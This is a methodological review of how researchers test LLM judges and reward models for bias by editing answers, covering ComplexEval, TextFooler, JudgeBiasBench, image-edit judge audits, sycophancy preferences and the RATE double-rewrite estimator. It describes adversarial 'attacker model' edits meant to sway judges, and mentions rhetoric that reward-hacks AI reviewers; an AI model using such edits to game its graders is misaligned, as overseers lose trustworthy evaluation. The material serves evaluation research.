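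On average, Llama labeled 67% of the edits meant to preserve meaning as having the same meaning, compared with 15% of a control group of edits that changed the content. Llama could therefore tell the two groups apart, but all the pairs came from six original texts, and Tran presents the results as a demonstration. In one published example, Llama accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is worrying because a checker that misses this change could easily miss a changed minus sign in a proof.

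A language model used as the checker may also share the bias of the LLM judge being tested. If both overrate wording from the reference, the checker may rate the edited answer as better than the original, and the tester will discard the item. This would remove the items on which the judge is most biased.

Using two measures, as Tran does, would still help in ComplexEval. One could measure how much closer the edit moved the answer to its reference, and the other whether the edit changed the answer's quality, but Li and colleagues report neither. If the edit barely moved the answer closer to its reference, a stable score would be little evidence about the judge.

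### How strict the limit should be

Any limit based on similarity needs a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can largely determine the result. Morris and colleagues showed this for TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms until a text classifier changes its prediction. TextFooler's limits on cosine similarity were loose enough that, in one film review, it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its prediction from positive to negative, which seems reasonable for the new wording.

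Morris and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement that the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28. The researchers avoided asking whether the texts were "similar" because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

They then used human judgements to choose stricter cut-offs, 0.9 for the similarity of individual words (TextFooler had used 0.5) and 0.98 for whole sentences. They also added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three datasets that people rated. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

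Loose synonyms had accounted for most of the attacks' success. When Morris and colleagues removed only the new limit on individual words, the success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the grammar checker raised it by less than two percentage points.

A higher success rate doesn't always mean a better attack. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of GeneticAttack, an older method. But when Morris and colleagues tested both under the same strict limits, GeneticAttack did slightly better, at 12.0% compared with 10.6%. The same caution applies to ComplexEval, whose two tiers differ in both their limits and their attacker models.

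Morris and colleagues conclude from the low success rates that the classifiers were relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. But strict limits may also exclude valid edits. A good paraphrase can use quite different words and fall below a cut-off of 0.98, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the classifiers would handle one. Strict limits also leave fewer examples to study. From 9,595 film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 successful edits and the stricter version produced 825.

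Tests of judges face the same trade-off. Suppose borrowing a few phrases from the reference raises a judge's score by 0.2 points. An edit limited to three changes might not reveal this bias in ComplexEval-Basic, which counts differences of up to half a point as ties. If the attacker model can rewrite the plot instead, the score may rise by 1.6 points, as it did for the design-studio story, but then nobody knows how much of the rise reflects a better story.

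The trade-off is easier to manage when the tester can identify the part of the answer that determines the correct verdict. In a flawed proof, the attacker model could leave the false equation and the steps before it untouched and freely change the layout and commentary around them. A program could then confirm that the protected lines were the same. A story has no equivalent part to protect, so the tester must either ask people to compare the two versions or use a statistical correction for the unintended changes.

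## Asking people about the edited answers

Suppose an attacker model turns the weaker of two answers into a bulleted list, and the judge switches to it. A tester could ask people whether the edit changed which answer is really better. If it did, the judge may have been right to switch. The tester could also ask people which answer they now prefer. If most of them prefer the list too, the judge's choice at least matches the opinions it is supposed to predict. Most studies ask only one of these questions, but the answers can differ, because someone may enjoy the list more and still think its content is worse.

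### Twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench

For JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, the researchers asked people about the quality of the edited answers. The benchmark tests ordinary LLM judges and reward models for twelve biases, many of which are also in CALM. It leaves out CALM's fallacy oversight because the researchers consider failing to notice bad reasoning a lack of ability rather than a bias.

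The answer pairs come from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection in which people chose the better answer, so the labels don't depend on another LLM judge as they do in ComplexEval-Basic. The researchers took 500 pairs for each bias and added the bias in one of four ways:

- For seven biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers. It adds the feature to the worse answer and weakens or removes it in the better one.
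- For gender and race bias, a short prefix such as "I am a woman." goes in front of the better answer, to see whether the judge turns against it.
- For bandwagon and "superficial reflection" bias, the answers stay the same. The judge reads that most people prefer the worse answer, or it finds the words "wait, wait, wait" between the two answers, as if the later one were a correction.
- For position bias, the answers swap places.

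Rewriting both answers makes the contrast between them stronger, but it also gives the attacker model two chances to change something it shouldn't.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged every pair in which an answer had changed and discarded the pair if its verdict didn't match the human label. It discarded 1,496 of 4,500 pairs, or about a third.

Gemini discarded 32% of the rewritten pairs and 38% of the pairs where the only edit was an added gender or race prefix. A prefix like "I am a woman." can hardly make a good answer worse than a bad one, so the discard rate doesn't show how many edits went wrong. Gemini's verdicts probably differed from many of the human labels even before the edits, and the bias being tested may sometimes have swayed its verdicts too. If it did, the filter removed some of the items that would have swayed other judges. Running the same check on the unedited pairs would have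 shown how many discards were due to the edits.

The researchers also built a set of training data in which GPT-4o both wrote the biased answers and checked them, discarding 11.9%. Another model, Qwen3-235B, repeated the check and agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7% of the items. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4o wasn't simply approving its own work, but the evidence is weak. If Qwen also discarded about 12%, the two models would agree 79% of the time even if both picked their discards at random (0.881² + 0.119²).

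### Results and the human check

The benchmark's measure is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit:

$$\mathrm{BSR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}} = y_i \wedge \hat{y}_i^{\text{bias}} \neq y_i\right]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}} = y_i\right]}$$

Here $y_i$ is the human label, and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{bias}}$ are the judge's verdicts before and after the edit. Unlike CALM's robustness rate, BSR excludes verdicts that change to match the human label.

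Averaged over all twelve biases, BSR ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically to judge. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 (11.8%) and o4-mini (12.3%) were among the least biased. ComplexEval suggests the opposite about reasoning models, but JudgeBiasBench has no references or rubrics for them to depend on.

To check the rewrites, two PhD students who work on language models read 100 of the pairs that had passed the filter. They found that the intended feature was present in 95% of the pairs and that the original quality order was unchanged in 97%. Before discussing their disagreements, they had agreed on the quality order for 97% of the pairs. The table shows the results of the human check alongside the BSR of two judges.

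| Bias | Pairs kept of 500 | BSR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | BSR, DeepSeek-R1 | Order survived (human check) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 291 | 11.2% | 22.5% | 16 of 16 |
| Authority | 380 | 3.1% | 10.6% | 12 of 12 |
| Beauty (attractive formatting) | 304 | 22.1% | 17.6% | 14 of 16 |
| Assertiveness | 351 | 5.9% | 11.6% | 15 of 16 |
| Sycophancy | 295 | 8.1% | 9.2% | 16 of 16 |
| Sentiment | 397 | 5.5% | 6.7% | 12 of 12 |
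| Concreteness | 362 | 1.7% | 10.0% | 12 of 12 |
| Gender | 327 | 10.3% | 8.9% | not checked |
| Race | 297 | 12.7% | 13.7% | not checked |
| Bandwagon | 500 | 19.5% | 15.1% | answers unchanged |
| Superficial reflection | 500 | 11.9% | 11.4% | answers unchanged |
| Position | 500 | 9.6% | 7.9% | answers unchanged |

This check is better than any in ComplexEval, and its question is the right one for a test with pairs. The students had to set the added feature aside and decide whether the originally preferred answer was still better in substance, even if the other answer now looked more appealing.

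The sample of 100 pairs is small, so with 97 successes, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 92% to 99%. The students also saw the original label and the definition of the bias, which may have made them more likely to confirm that the order was preserved. Their 97% agreement is only slightly more than chance would produce, since two people who each said "yes" to a random 97% of the pairs would agree 94% of the time.

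Two of the three failures involve formatting, which is also where Claude's BSR is highest. One item that a model checker discarded shows why formatting is difficult. A user writes "I want to argue with you", and the better answer offers a civil debate. The attacker model was supposed to make the other answer look nicer, but it turned that answer into a structured, informative guide to arguing well, which a judge would have good reason to prefer.

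The reward models' results suggest that the rewrites did more than add a bias. One of these models, Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2, judged 2,381 of the 3,004 pairs correctly before the edit. Afterward, 639 of those verdicts became wrong, but 182 of its 623 wrong verdicts became right, even though every edit was supposed to make the worse answer more attractive. Sampling noise can't explain this, because a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so some rewrites must have moved the verdict toward the better answer. The model's BSR is 26.6%, but its accuracy fell by only 15.2 percentage points.

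Something similar happened when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to resist the biases. Its BSR fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, but it was now more accurate on the edited pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%). A judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. Perhaps the filter had selected unusually clear edited pairs, or perhaps the judge had learned to mark the features down, since the answer containing them was always the worse one in its training data. Adding the same features to the better answer would show which explanation is right.

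### Edits that leave the answer's text alone

A tester can avoid much of this by adding a note to the answer instead of rewriting it. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of edit. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made a favorable and an unfavorable version for each of seven biases. Judges scored every version from 1 to 10.

Four of the edits add a short statement and leave the original answer unchanged. For example, the bandwagon edit adds that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful, or that 87% found it unhelpful, and the prestige edit puts "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of it. In the other three edits, a language model changes the answer itself. It rewords parts of the answer for the verbosity and sentiment edits, and inserts citations for the authority edit.

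The table gives the average change in score for one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, whose average score without any edit was 5.84.

| Edit | Original text | Favorable version | Unfavorable version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandwagon | identical | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Diversity (the author's social identity) | identical | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Refinement (a statement about revision) | identical | +0.78 | −0.57 |
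| Prestige | identical | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Authority | citations added | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Verbosity | reworded | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Sentiment | reworded | +0.17 | −0.07 |

The largest changes come from edits that leave the text identical, so damage to the wording can't explain them. All seven judges, not just a small model, gave lower scores on average after the unfavorable edits. The average drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B.

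However, a test can be invalid even when the answer's text is identical. Llama lowered its score by 0.46 points when a note said that reviewers had *liked* the answer. It may have treated the note as part of the answer, and an answer that ends by citing praise from reviewers is arguably a bit worse. If the note's presence and its message have separate effects that add up, its presence lowers the score by about 1.0 points (the average of −0.46 and −1.56), and its message moves the score by about 0.55 in either direction. Only the second figure measures a reaction to other people's opinions. A neutral note, such as one saying that reviewers had read the answer, would let researchers measure the two effects separately.

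Xu and colleagues had people rate the quality of the reworded answers and report no significant loss from the verbosity and sentiment edits. This suggests that the edits caused no large loss, but a small one could be missed if the ratings were too few or too variable. The changes in the judge's score are also small. Attributing a change of 0.16 points to bias would require human ratings precise enough to rule out a quality change of about that size. It would be more useful to report a confidence interval for the change in human ratings and compare it with the change in the judge's score.

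### Testing the people and models that check

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, found little consistency in how earlier studies had handled this problem. Some assumed that their edits were harmless. reWordBench checked a small sample by hand. RM-Bench didn't check its rewritten answers, and FRAME, a test of judges that grade images, didn't check its manipulations. Agarwal and colleagues had three annotators check each of 480 items, and Yichen Huang and Timothy Baldwin avoided the question by having people rate both versions.

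Huang and colleagues study judges of image editing. A user asks a model to change a picture, for instance by removing a car, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10 on how well it follows the instruction, how good the edit looks and how well it preserves the rest of the picture. The researchers took 1,196 of these results and added thirteen cues that shouldn't affect the score. Ten of the cues alter the image, for example by adding a border, a caption or a small sticker.

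For tests of text judges, the most useful part of their procedure is the test of the checkers themselves. They had three models compare each image before and after the cue was added, and they included two kinds of control. For the placebo, they saved the image again in a way that changes nothing visible, so a checker that reports a change is wrong. For the known violation, they blurred the edited area or undid some or all of the edit.

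These controls showed that GPT-4o-mini was poor at recognizing when an edit had been completely undone. It detected only 3 of 93 such reversals, while Gemini 3.5 detected 88. GPT-4o-mini did detect blur in 83 of 93 cases and rarely objected to the placebo, so it would have looked reliable without the complete reversals. The researchers' filtered analysis required approval from two models, one of which was GPT-4o-mini, and they acknowledge that it added little on whether the edit still followed the instruction. ComplexEval could use the same kind of control. Before relying on a model to check that a flawed proof still contains its error, a tester could give it some proofs in which the error has been repaired.

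People also checked 30 examples of each of the ten image cues and marked whether the cue had changed how well the edit was done ("No", "Slightly" or "Yes"). In the larger batch of 180 images, which included 30 placebos, they didn't know which cue each image had. A second person labeled 60 of the 180 and agreed with the first on 98.3% of them, though both knew the study's hypothesis.

The check mattered most for one cue, an inset that magnifies the edited area in a corner of the picture. Only 2 of its 30 examples got a "Yes", which isn't significantly more than the placebo's 0, but 11 got a "Yes" or a "Slightly", compared with none for the placebo. Two of the three model checkers also flagged it unusually often. Huang and colleagues therefore left it out of their totals, even though it had lowered Gemini 3.5's score for editing quality by 2.15 points, more than any other cue.

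Leaving it out didn't change the overall conclusion that harmless cues move the judges' scores. In 34 of the remaining 55 combinations of judge and cue, the cue moved the editing-quality scores by more than the judge's noise. When the researchers kept only images that had passed both model checkers, every effect that was significant in both analyses kept its direction. This test is fairly lenient because it doesn't count effects that lost their significance as failures.

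Some of the remaining effects may still be fair criticism. The human annotators had to ignore stickers and overlays and consider only whether the requested edit had survived. If the instruction was to remove a car and the car was still gone, the right answer was "No", regardless of any overlays. But the judges also had to score how well the result preserved the rest of the image, which an unrequested sticker changes. All five judges lowered that score because of the sticker, by between 0.45 and 1.71 points. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that settling this would require people to rate both versions on the judge's own criteria.

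### How many bad edits a result can survive

Even if people find no failures in a sample of 30 edited answers, a fair number of the other edits may be bad. If 9% of all the edits had changed the quality, a sample of 30 would still contain no failures about 6% of the time. So it is worth working out how much a failure rate of around 10% would matter.

Suppose a tester edits 100 items and the judge's verdict changes on 25 of them, an attack success rate of 25%. Suppose also that 10 of the edits really changed the quality order. If the verdict changed on all 10 of those items, only 15 of the successes can be evidence of bias. If it changed on none of them, all 25 can. The possible bias rate is therefore between 15% and 25% of all items, or between 16.7% and 27.8% of the 90 valid ones.

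In general, if $a$ is the attack success rate and $v$ is the share of invalid items, the share $b$ of all items that are both valid and successful satisfies

$$\max(0,\; a - v) \;\le\; b \;\le\; \min(a,\; 1 - v)$$

The true figure is probably near the lower end, because a competent judge should switch when an edit changes which answer is better. If the judge switched on 8 of the 10 invalid items, 17 successes would remain.

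Noise lowers the count further. If 8% of verdicts on the valid items would have changed without an edit, about 7 of the successes on those items are noise. Of the 25 apparent successes out of 100, that leaves between about 8 and 18 as evidence of bias.

In the human check of JudgeBiasBench, two of the 16 formatting edits (12.5%) changed the quality order. By the same calculation, if that rate also holds for the pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet originally judged correctly, between 9.6% and 22.1% of those verdicts can still count as formatting bias. But with 16 examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 36%. At the top of that range, edits that changed the quality order could account for Claude's entire score.

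Even if nobody has checked the edits, we can estimate how many bad ones it would take to explain a result. GPT-4o-mini's success rate under ComplexEval's format attack in mathematics was 47 points above its baseline, so the edits would have to have accidentally repaired nearly half of the proofs, which seems unlikely. DeepSeek-V3's gap under the format attack in role-play was 8 points, and it wouldn't be surprising if 8% of the edits were bad.

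### When the order survives but the gap shrinks

The calculation assumes that every edit either reverses the quality order or does no harm. But an edit can improve the weaker answer without making it the better one. People would then correctly report that the order was unchanged, even though the edit had made the comparison harder for the judge.

Suppose the better answer deserves a 7 and the weaker one a 6. An unbiased judge scores each answer separately, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between its two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the judge picks the wrong answer 8% of the time. Now suppose an edit improves the weaker answer from 6 to 6.8. The weaker answer is still weaker, but the judge now picks it 39% of the time. A tester would see this increase in errors even though every item had passed the human check and the judge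 had no bias.

The edits in ComplexEval-Basic could easily have improved the weaker answers, because the attacker model read a good answer before it edited a weaker one. Asking people only whether the better answer is still better would help, but it wouldn't rule out this explanation for the loss of accuracy. Having people score the weaker answer before and after the edit, without knowing which version is which, would be more informative. If their average score rose by 0.8 points, the judges' higher scores would hardly be evidence of bias.

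The problem is worse for tests that score single answers. The image-editing audit's instructions define "Slightly" as a change too small to affect which of two edits the annotator would prefer. That limit is sensible for comparisons, but the audit also counts small changes in scores from 1 to 10, and a slight difference in quality may justify a small change in score.

People can also miss faults that the judge detects. The experts who labeled ComplexEval's proofs often disagreed about the first error, so a less expert reader could easily approve an edit that repaired a proof or introduced an earlier error.

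### When people's preferences shift too

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, edited answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. An edit to add jargon might turn a plain statement that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They used a method called RATE, which rewrites each answer twice to reduce unintended changes. For each feature, three people said which version they preferred in each of 100 pairs, and the researchers used the majority preference.

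The researchers used two measures. Skew is how often the judge prefers the version with the exaggerated feature:

$$\mathrm{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\Delta s_i > 0\right]$$

where $\Delta s_i$ is the judge's score for the exaggerated version minus its score for the other one. Miscalibration is how often the judge disagrees with the human majority:

$$\mathrm{Miscal} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\, \mathbb{1}\left[\Delta s_i > 0\right] - h_i \,\right|$$

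where $h_i$ is 1 if the majority preferred the exaggerated version and 0 if it didn't.

If people prefer the exaggerated version 80% of the time, an unbiased judge that is supposed to predict their preferences should also have a skew of about 80%, not 50%. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compare the judge's skew with the human skew.

For structure, the reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, although the models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. If both figures are averages over the reward models, people must have chosen the structured version at least about 74.5% of the time, because the two rates can't differ by more than the rate of disagreement. Without the human comparison, the 89.5% figure would look like a strong bias.

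A judge's shift in preference after an edit is weaker evidence of bias if people shift the same way. When the edit turns an answer into a list, people may prefer the list because it's easier to use, in which case the edit improved the answer. Even if the list is no better, the judge learned its preference from people or at least matches theirs, so it isn't making an additional mistake. But readers can be wrong about quality. They may like a flawed proof, which the judge should still mark as flawed, and a judge that copies their weakness for flattery would reward flattery.

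A shift in an LLM judge's preference is stronger evidence of bias when people don't share it. The three LLM judges in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. The gap between models and people was also large for vagueness. On questions about language-processing research, where a good answer should be specific, the models often preferred answers with many broad claims to answers with a few precise ones.

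Miscalibration is harder to interpret than skew. Reward models had a similar skew to people on sycophancy but still disagreed with them on many individual pairs. This can happen because disagreements in opposite directions cancel when skews are compared but all add to miscalibration. If $p$ is the share of pairs where only the judge preferred the exaggerated version and $q$ is the share where only people did, the difference in skew is $p - q$ and the miscalibration is $p + q$.

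A second group of people might also have disagreed with the first in these cases. Suppose 70% of readers would prefer the exaggerated version of an answer. The majority of a panel of three would then prefer it 78% of the time, so two such panels would disagree 34% of the time (2 × 0.78 × 0.22). A judge that predicted a panel's preference as well as a second panel does would therefore have a miscalibration of 34% on such pairs. The study's average was slightly higher, at 39.4%.

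Skew is less affected, because random disagreements between panels mostly cancel out over 100 pairs. On average, the reward models' skew differed from the human skew by 20.5 percentage points, which is too much for a few undecided readers to explain. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was worse. This reduced the average difference in skew to 10.0 points, but miscalibration fell only to 32.5%, as one would expect if much of it came from pairs on which readers disagree.

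## RATE: rewriting twice to cancel unwanted changes

Human checks can catch edits that go wrong, but nearly every rewrite also makes small side changes, such as correcting a typo or smoothing a sentence, which are easy to miss and may still change a score. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), the method Bharadwaj and colleagues used to make their pairs, tries to make these changes cancel. A language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change the attribute back. RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the score of the original.

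RATE was designed for reward models, which take a prompt and an answer and return a score meant to reflect how good people would find the answer. An LLM judge that scores one answer at a time does almost the same thing, but a typical reward model gives no reasons, and its scores have no noise that would require a baseline.

### The average treatment effect

Suppose the attribute is positive sentiment, and each answer either has it ($W = 1$) or lacks it ($W = 0$). The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average difference in score between a positive and a negative version of the same answer, if nothing else differs:

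$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the two versions of the answer. The data contain only one version of each answer, so researchers have to estimate what the other would score.

The simplest estimate of sentiment's effect is the average score of the positive answers minus that of the negative ones, but unaltered positive and negative answers usually differ in other ways too. If the negative answers have more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will score the positive answers higher on average, even if sentiment has no effect on its scores. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the groups will still differ.

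Rewriting each answer keeps most of its content the same, but the rewriter also makes unrequested changes. When Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change only the attribute, it still corrected typos.

### A worked example

Suppose an answer lacks the attribute, contains typos and gets a score of 3.0 from the reward model. Adding the attribute would raise the score by 0.2 points, and fixing the typos would raise it by 0.5.

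| Version | Attribute | Typos | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | no | yes | 3.0 |
| Changed (one rewrite) | yes | no | 3.7 |
| Reverted (two rewrites) | no | no | 3.5 |

Comparing the changed version with the original suggests that the attribute adds 0.7 points, but 0.5 of that comes from fixing the typos. Comparing the changed version with the reverted one gives the correct effect, 3.7 − 3.5 = 0.2, because neither has typos. The rewriter mustn't see the original when it makes the reverted version. Otherwise it could copy the original, typos included, and the estimate would be 0.7 again.

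If the original already has the attribute and scores 3.0, the changed version lacks both the attribute and the typos, so it scores 3.3. The reverted version scores 3.5. The double rewrite again gives 3.5 − 3.3 = 0.2, while the single rewrite gives 3.0 − 3.3 = −0.3.

The single-rewrite estimate is therefore 0.5 too high in one direction and 0.5 too low in the other. These errors would cancel in a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of answer and the same number of typos in each. Many tests of judges edit in only one direction, so their errors don't cancel this way. ComplexEval, for instance, edits each answer once, and its reference-based edits only ever make answers more like the reference.

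In general, if $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ is answer $y$ rewritten to have attribute value $w$, the estimate for one answer (leaving out the prompt) is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)), & \text{if } y \text{ lacks the attribute} \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)), & \text{if } y \text{ has it} \end{cases}$$

RATE's estimate of the ATE is the average of $\delta$ over all the answers.

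### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues divide an answer's features into three groups: the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that the rewriter never alters (perhaps the topic), and features $\xi$ that it may alter (such as spelling). They then assume that:

- Side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a review negative as when it makes one positive.
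- The effect of side changes on the score is additive, so that $R = R_{W,Z}(X, W, Z) + R_{\xi}(X, \xi)$. Fixing the typos must be worth the same in a negative review as in a positive one.

Let $\xi_1$ be the side features of the rewrite that has the attribute and $\xi_0$ those of the rewrite that lacks it. The expected value of $\delta$ is then

$$R_{W,Z}(X,1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(X,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(X,\xi_1)] - \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(X,\xi_0)]$$

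Under the first assumption, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_0$ come from the same distribution, so the last two terms cancel and only the effect of the attribute remains. If some ordinary conditions also hold, such as bounded scores and independently sampled answers, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is unbiased and that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of answers. Real rewriters may not meet the assumptions, and Reber and colleagues say they wanted only to show that the method can work in principle.

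The first assumption also requires the side features to have the same distribution after one rewrite as after two, so the second rewrite must not improve the text further. If the second rewrite in the worked example smooths the prose and adds another 0.3 points, the reverted version scores 3.8 and the attribute seems to be worth −0.1.

One of the published examples may show this. The original answer to a question about why shaking our limbs after stretching feels good has about 70 words and scores 0.113. GPT-4o lengthens it to about 120 words, which raises the score to 0.127, and then shortens that version to about 55 words, which scores 0.138. Length therefore lowers the score by 0.011 according to the double rewrite, but raises it by 0.013 according to the single rewrite. The reward model may favor short answers, but it may also be rewarding prose that GPT-4o has tidied twice.

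If the effects aren't additive, RATE's estimate can still be meaningful, but it applies to text rewritten by GPT-4o rather than to the originals. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for a citation in a clean answer and nothing for one in a sloppy answer. RATE will report about 0.2 even if most of the originals are sloppy, because it compares two versions that GPT-4o has cleaned up.

### Tests where the right answer is known

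Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, varying the share of words affected, and scored all the reviews with the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1.

With more typos, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both made it look as though the reward model gave reviews lower scores for opening with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In one example, a review with typos in 30% of its words scores −7.6, and both rewrites score −5.6. Comparing the original with one rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for the vowel, and comparing the two rewrites gives 0. GPT-4o doesn't have to fix every typo for this to work. In another example, it corrected only the first sentence, but both rewrites kept the same remaining typos and had almost the same score.

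Another test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, since a review's length shouldn't affect whether it counts as positive. Across samples drawn from a pool of film reviews, the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. The simple comparison was very sensitive to this change. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed close to zero, although those from the single rewrite drifted downwards. RATE's advantage over a single rewrite was much smaller here than with the typos.

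In a third test, they measured the effect of helpfulness on the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM, using 5,148 answers in which they made helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. RATE's estimate changed the least, but nobody knows the true effect, and an estimate that was always too low by the same amount would be just as stable.

They then applied RATE to existing reward models. Its estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than those from the simple comparison, while its estimates for sentiment were larger. They suggest that much of the apparent "length bias" in reward models may come from comparing long and short answers that also differ in other ways. NCSOFT had built a reward model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. Based on RATE's estimates, the new model reduced length bias less than the simple comparison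 implies, and may have started to penalize complexity.

### Side changes that don't cancel

RATE doesn't cancel a side change that the rewriter makes in one direction and undoes in the other. One answer in the published examples lists what a degree in criminal justice qualifies someone to do. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed "able to" to "unable to", which presumably made the list false. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. RATE therefore puts the effect of sentiment on this answer at 0.070, almost the same as the single rewrite's 0.068, but some or all of that effect is probably due to the false claim rather than the sentiment.

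The problem is subtler with length. Suppose GPT-4o adds a fact whenever it lengthens an answer but keeps all the facts when it shortens one. Suppose also that the extra length raises the score by 0.2 points and the new fact raises it by 0.5.

- A short original scores 3.0. The long version, with the new fact, scores 3.7, and the shortened one keeps the fact and scores 3.5. The estimate is 0.2, which is correct.
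- A long original also scores 3.0. The short version scores 2.8, and the lengthened one gains a fact and scores 3.5. The estimate is 0.7.

So RATE can be right for one group of answers and wrong for the other. Reber and colleagues estimate the effect separately for answers that originally have the attribute and those that don't. Comparing the two estimates can help reveal the problem, though the true effects may also differ between the groups.

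Sometimes the rewriter can't change the attribute back. Asked to make a list of five hit songs unhelpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Asked to make that helpful, it added a friendly phrase and a colon but no songs. The original scored 0.102, the unhelpful version 0.059 and the second rewrite 0.068. Across the eight published examples that start from a helpful answer, the estimated effect of helpfulness averages 0.038 points with a single rewrite and 0.001 with a double rewrite. Eight examples are too few to prove much, but RATE may well underestimate the effect of helpfulness when the second rewrite doesn't restore the lost content.

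*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), a study of medical language models, offers some evidence that how much a rewriter loses depends on the original text. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts from inputs in one voice, but only 84% and 81% from inputs in two more distinctive voices. The study didn't test RATE, but if GPT-4o also loses more facts when it rewrites an angry answer than a cheerful one, those losses won't cancel.

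Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites to check that the attribute changed, and leaving out data where the attribute makes no sense. For example, when GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be more positive and then negative, the clothes ended up "annoyingly the same size". Reading is less reliable for catching unintended changes, so they also compare the originals' scores with those of the reverted versions. If the scores differ, the rewriter has changed something else. But matching scores don't prove that the method worked, as the degree example shows.

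### Other ways to handle imperfect rewrites

A tester can avoid comparing a text rewritten once with a text rewritten twice by making both versions directly from the original. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) does this for scientific papers, with one version in each direction for each of six rhetorical features. Each version goes through the rewriter once, so polish that builds up with each rewrite should affect both equally. A fact that the rewriter adds to only one version would still distort the result.

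*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also edits in both directions, but on different answers. It adds a behavior to the lower-scoring of two answers and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and accepts the behavior as an explanation only if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it. This guards against a rewriter that improves everything, because such a rewriter would raise both scores. But the test can also reject real effects. In the worked example, removing an attribute worth 0.2 while fixing typos worth 0.5 raises the score, so the attribute would fail.

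He and colleagues also criticize methods like RATE for testing only attributes chosen in advance, which may be too broad or miss what the model rewards. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, object that measuring an effect doesn't make a reward model more robust. They instead use single, imperfect rewrites as training data. Neither objection disputes the accuracy of RATE's estimates.

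*VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several LLM judges, treats imperfect rewrites as a source of error and uses checks to keep that error small compared with the intended change. RATE can tolerate much larger unwanted changes, provided they are the same in both directions. The two approaches could be combined, using checks to discard rewrites that change a fact and double rewriting to cancel the polish that rewriting adds.

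### Using RATE on a type-level attack

A type-level attack suits RATE because it changes the same attribute in every answer. Suppose the recipe gives a flawed proof the same notation and layout as the reference solution. The tester would need a second recipe to undo this, such as one that replaces the notation and lays the proof out in plain numbered steps. The judge would then grade both rewrites against the same reference. If it misses errors after any rewording, it should miss about as many in both versions. If it misses more in the version that looks like the reference, the resemblance is probably responsible.

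The attacker model must not repair the error, because the reverted proof would then probably be correct too, and the judge would have no error to find in either version. A repair breaks the additivity assumption, since layout can only hide an error that is present. The tester would still have to check each proof and discard the repaired ones.

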